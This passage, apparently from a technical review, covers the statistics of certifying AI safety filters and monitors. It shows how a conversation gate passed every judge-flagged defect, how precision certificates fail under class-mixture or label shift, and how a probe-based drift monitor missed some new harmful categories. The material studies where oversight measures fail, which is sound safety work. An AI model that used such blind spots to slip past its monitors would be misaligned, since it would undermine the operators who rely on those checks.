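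The data don't establish such a recall. Even if we treat the nine recurring problems as a random sample of defective conversations, which they aren't, catching two of them gives an exact lower limit on recall of only 0.028 when δ is split equally. The corresponding upper limit on the alarm rate is 0.037. Since 0.037/0.028 exceeds 1, the only upper bound we can certify on the share of defective conversations is the trivial bound of 1.

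The gate's design explains much of its lack of alarms. It fails a conversation only if the assistant crashes, gives no response or violates a fixed rule, and it doesn't use the judge's quality scores. The judge noted suspected bugs in 125 of a set of 220 conversations, and the gate passed them all. Most of the notes described problems with the shopping cart or with confirming an order. The gate's alarm rate is the same whether or not such a defect is present, so J is zero and the operator can't estimate how often these defects occur from the gate's alarms, however much traffic there is. Connecting the scores to the gate would make some of this information usable, but the operator would still have to measure the gate's error rates.

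When the gate does flag conversations, the estimated share of defects depends heavily on its false-alarm rate. If it flags 10% of conversations and has a recall of 0.20, the estimate is 50% with no false alarms and 33% with a false-alarm rate of 5%. Zhang and colleagues assumed these false-alarm rates for illustration. The conversations were also simulated, with extra weight on difficult cases, so the percentages don't describe the assistant's live traffic.

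The human labels were imperfect too. Two reviewers independently examined 80 conversations. One found defects in 15 and the other in 9, including 8 that both flagged. In seven of the eight disagreements, one reviewer had missed a real defect. A certificate based on such labels bounds disagreement with the reviewers, and the true rate of defects may be higher.

### Filters that act only when confident

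A selective filter acts only on items whose confidence score passes a threshold, and leaves the rest to a person or another system. Its precision is the share of correct decisions among the items it acts on, and its coverage is the share of all items it acts on. Priye and colleagues study how often a finite sample is enough to certify this precision. A sample certifies it if the exact binomial upper limit on the error rate among the items acted on is no higher than the permitted error.

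With a required precision of 0.90 and δ = 0.05, for example, a sample of 179 served items may contain at most 11 mistakes. If the filter's true error rate on such items is 5%, it stays within that limit about 80% of the time. Certifying several groups at once, such as different types of harmful content, divides δ among them. Priye and colleagues calculate how many served calibration items each group needs for the same 80% chance:

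| Groups | True error rate | Items needed per group | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 179 | 179 |
| 50 | 5% | 450 | 22,500 |
| 50 | 9% | 13,407 | 670,350 |

Dividing δ by fifty raises the sample size needed per group by a factor of only 2.5. Moving the true error rate from 5% to 9% raises it by a further factor of 30, because 9% is harder to distinguish from the permitted 10%. An operator could merge groups to reduce the total, but a certificate for a merged group doesn't cover its parts separately. The operator could also divide δ unequally, giving more to groups that are close to passing. In simulations, an allocation based on noisy planning data increased coverage by 0.011 on average.

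Requiring higher precision also reduces coverage, the share of cases a filter can act on. A filter for a language model's calls to software tools could act on all of them when the required precision was 0.70, but on only 17% when it was 0.90. At 0.90, a comment-moderation filter kept 97% coverage when all comments were treated as a single group, and 85% when five groups needed separate certificates.

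These certificates hold for the population that supplied the calibration items. Precision can change with the class mixture even under label shift, as the first section showed for our filter. If we treat our filter's 2,000 source items as one random sample, we can certify from 20 mistakes among 820 flagged items that at least 96% of flagged items are positive. In a target with 23.1% positives, 0.185/0.200, or about 92%, of flagged items are positive, so the certificate is false there.

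Priye and colleagues tested a change in class mixture on CLINC150 by raising the out-of-scope share to 30%. Using five trained models, with 30 repetitions for each, they compared an unchanged policy with two kinds of reweighting. The first used the known class proportions and rejection sampling to make the calibration data match the new mixture. The second estimated the weights with a separate classifier that distinguishes the old data from the new.

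| Policy at 30% out-of-scope requests | Precision | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 0.753 | Not given |
| Exact weights | 0.935 | 0.455 |
| Estimated weights | 0.867 | 0.687 |

With exact weights, precision returned above the study's default requirement of 0.90, but the filter acted on less than half the traffic. This low coverage results partly from discarding calibration data. If 6.25% of the calibration items are out of scope, rejection sampling keeps all of those and only about 16% of the others, or 21% of the total. Estimated weights preserved more coverage but left precision below 0.90. The weight-region methods from the section on certificates would allow for uncertainty in the weights, but the experiment didn't test them.

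Reweighting failed altogether when the correct outcomes changed but the inputs did not. Priye and colleagues simulated this by turning some of the models' confident correct decisions into errors. All the input weights are then 1, so reweighting changes nothing. When they changed 5% of these decisions, fresh labels restored precision to 0.913, with coverage of 0.517. When they changed 10%, no repetition produced a certificate. A monitor that labelled 5% of the traffic detected a 2.5% change within 2,000 checked items only 11.3% of the time.

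### Estimating when a safety classifier is right

Sandoval and Topcu (2026), in *Regime-Conditional Verification*, try to estimate whether each decision is correct without labelling it. A safety classifier based on a language model may have internal features that are relevant to an operator's policy even if its final decision ignores them. Their method uses these features and examples labelled under the policy to train separate probes, which are small logistic-regression models, for "safe" and "unsafe" decisions. Each probe estimates the probability that a decision is correct, and the method reverses the decision if that probability is below one half.

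The method was tested with three safety classifiers on two collections of prompts and replies, using GPT-5-Nano to label items under the policy. Agreement with those labels rose in all six combinations of classifier and collection, with the largest rise, from 0.787 to 0.920, for the Beaver classifier. The method caught between 29% and 81% of the unsafe items that the original classifiers had passed. The change in the share of safe items blocked ranged from a fall of 5.3 percentage points to a rise of 7.0.

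Agreement with human labels rose in only four of the six combinations. For the WildGuard classifier on one collection, it fell from 0.987 to 0.957, even though agreement with GPT-5-Nano rose. The probes had learned GPT-5-Nano's version of the policy, including where it differed from the human version.

If the probe is calibrated on current traffic, averaging its correctness estimates over all decisions gives the true share of correct ones. Sandoval and Topcu prove this identity but note that drift can destroy the calibration it depends on. Even if the probe stays calibrated, an average over a finite sample is only a plug-in estimate of that share and does not guarantee it.

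A change in class mixture alone can make a calibrated probe miscalibrated. Suppose a probe estimates our filter's error probability from the filter's output alone. On the source, it would correctly assign an error probability of 2.4% to flagged items and 16.9% to unflagged ones. In a target with 90% positives, where the filter flags 72.2% of items, the probe's average estimate would be 6.5%, but the true error rate would be 18.2%. A probe with richer inputs can do better. If its inputs separated the classes perfectly, a change in mixture alone wouldn't affect its calibration, as explained in the section on disjoint classes.

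Sandoval and Topcu use falling correctness estimates as an alarm for drift. They gradually added one of ten held-out categories of harmful content to a stream of recorded traffic, up to a share of 30%. The monitor raised an alarm in all 100 of these runs, at a median share of 11.5%. It also raised an alarm in 14 of 90 runs without added content. The monitor was less reliable after several rounds of drift and repair. When they added categories one after another and reset its baseline each time, it raised no alarm for two of the later categories. The absence of an alarm therefore can't certify that the error rate has stayed low.

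After an alarm, the operator labels new items and retrains the probes. In 79 of 100 simulated episodes, this brought performance back within five percentage points of the original standard, using a median of 600 labels. The acceptance test compares observed rates on 300 labelled items. The observed share of unsafe items caught has a standard error of 3 to 7 percentage points, so passing doesn't prove that the true rate is within tolerance.

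A similar check could produce a certificate if the 300 items were a fresh random sample of the traffic. Suppose the operator allows up to four attempts, each with a failure probability of 0.05/4. If a repaired classifier disagrees with the labels on 17 of the 300 items, the upper limit on its disagreement rate on the traffic is about 0.095. This certificate does not require the probe to be calibrated.
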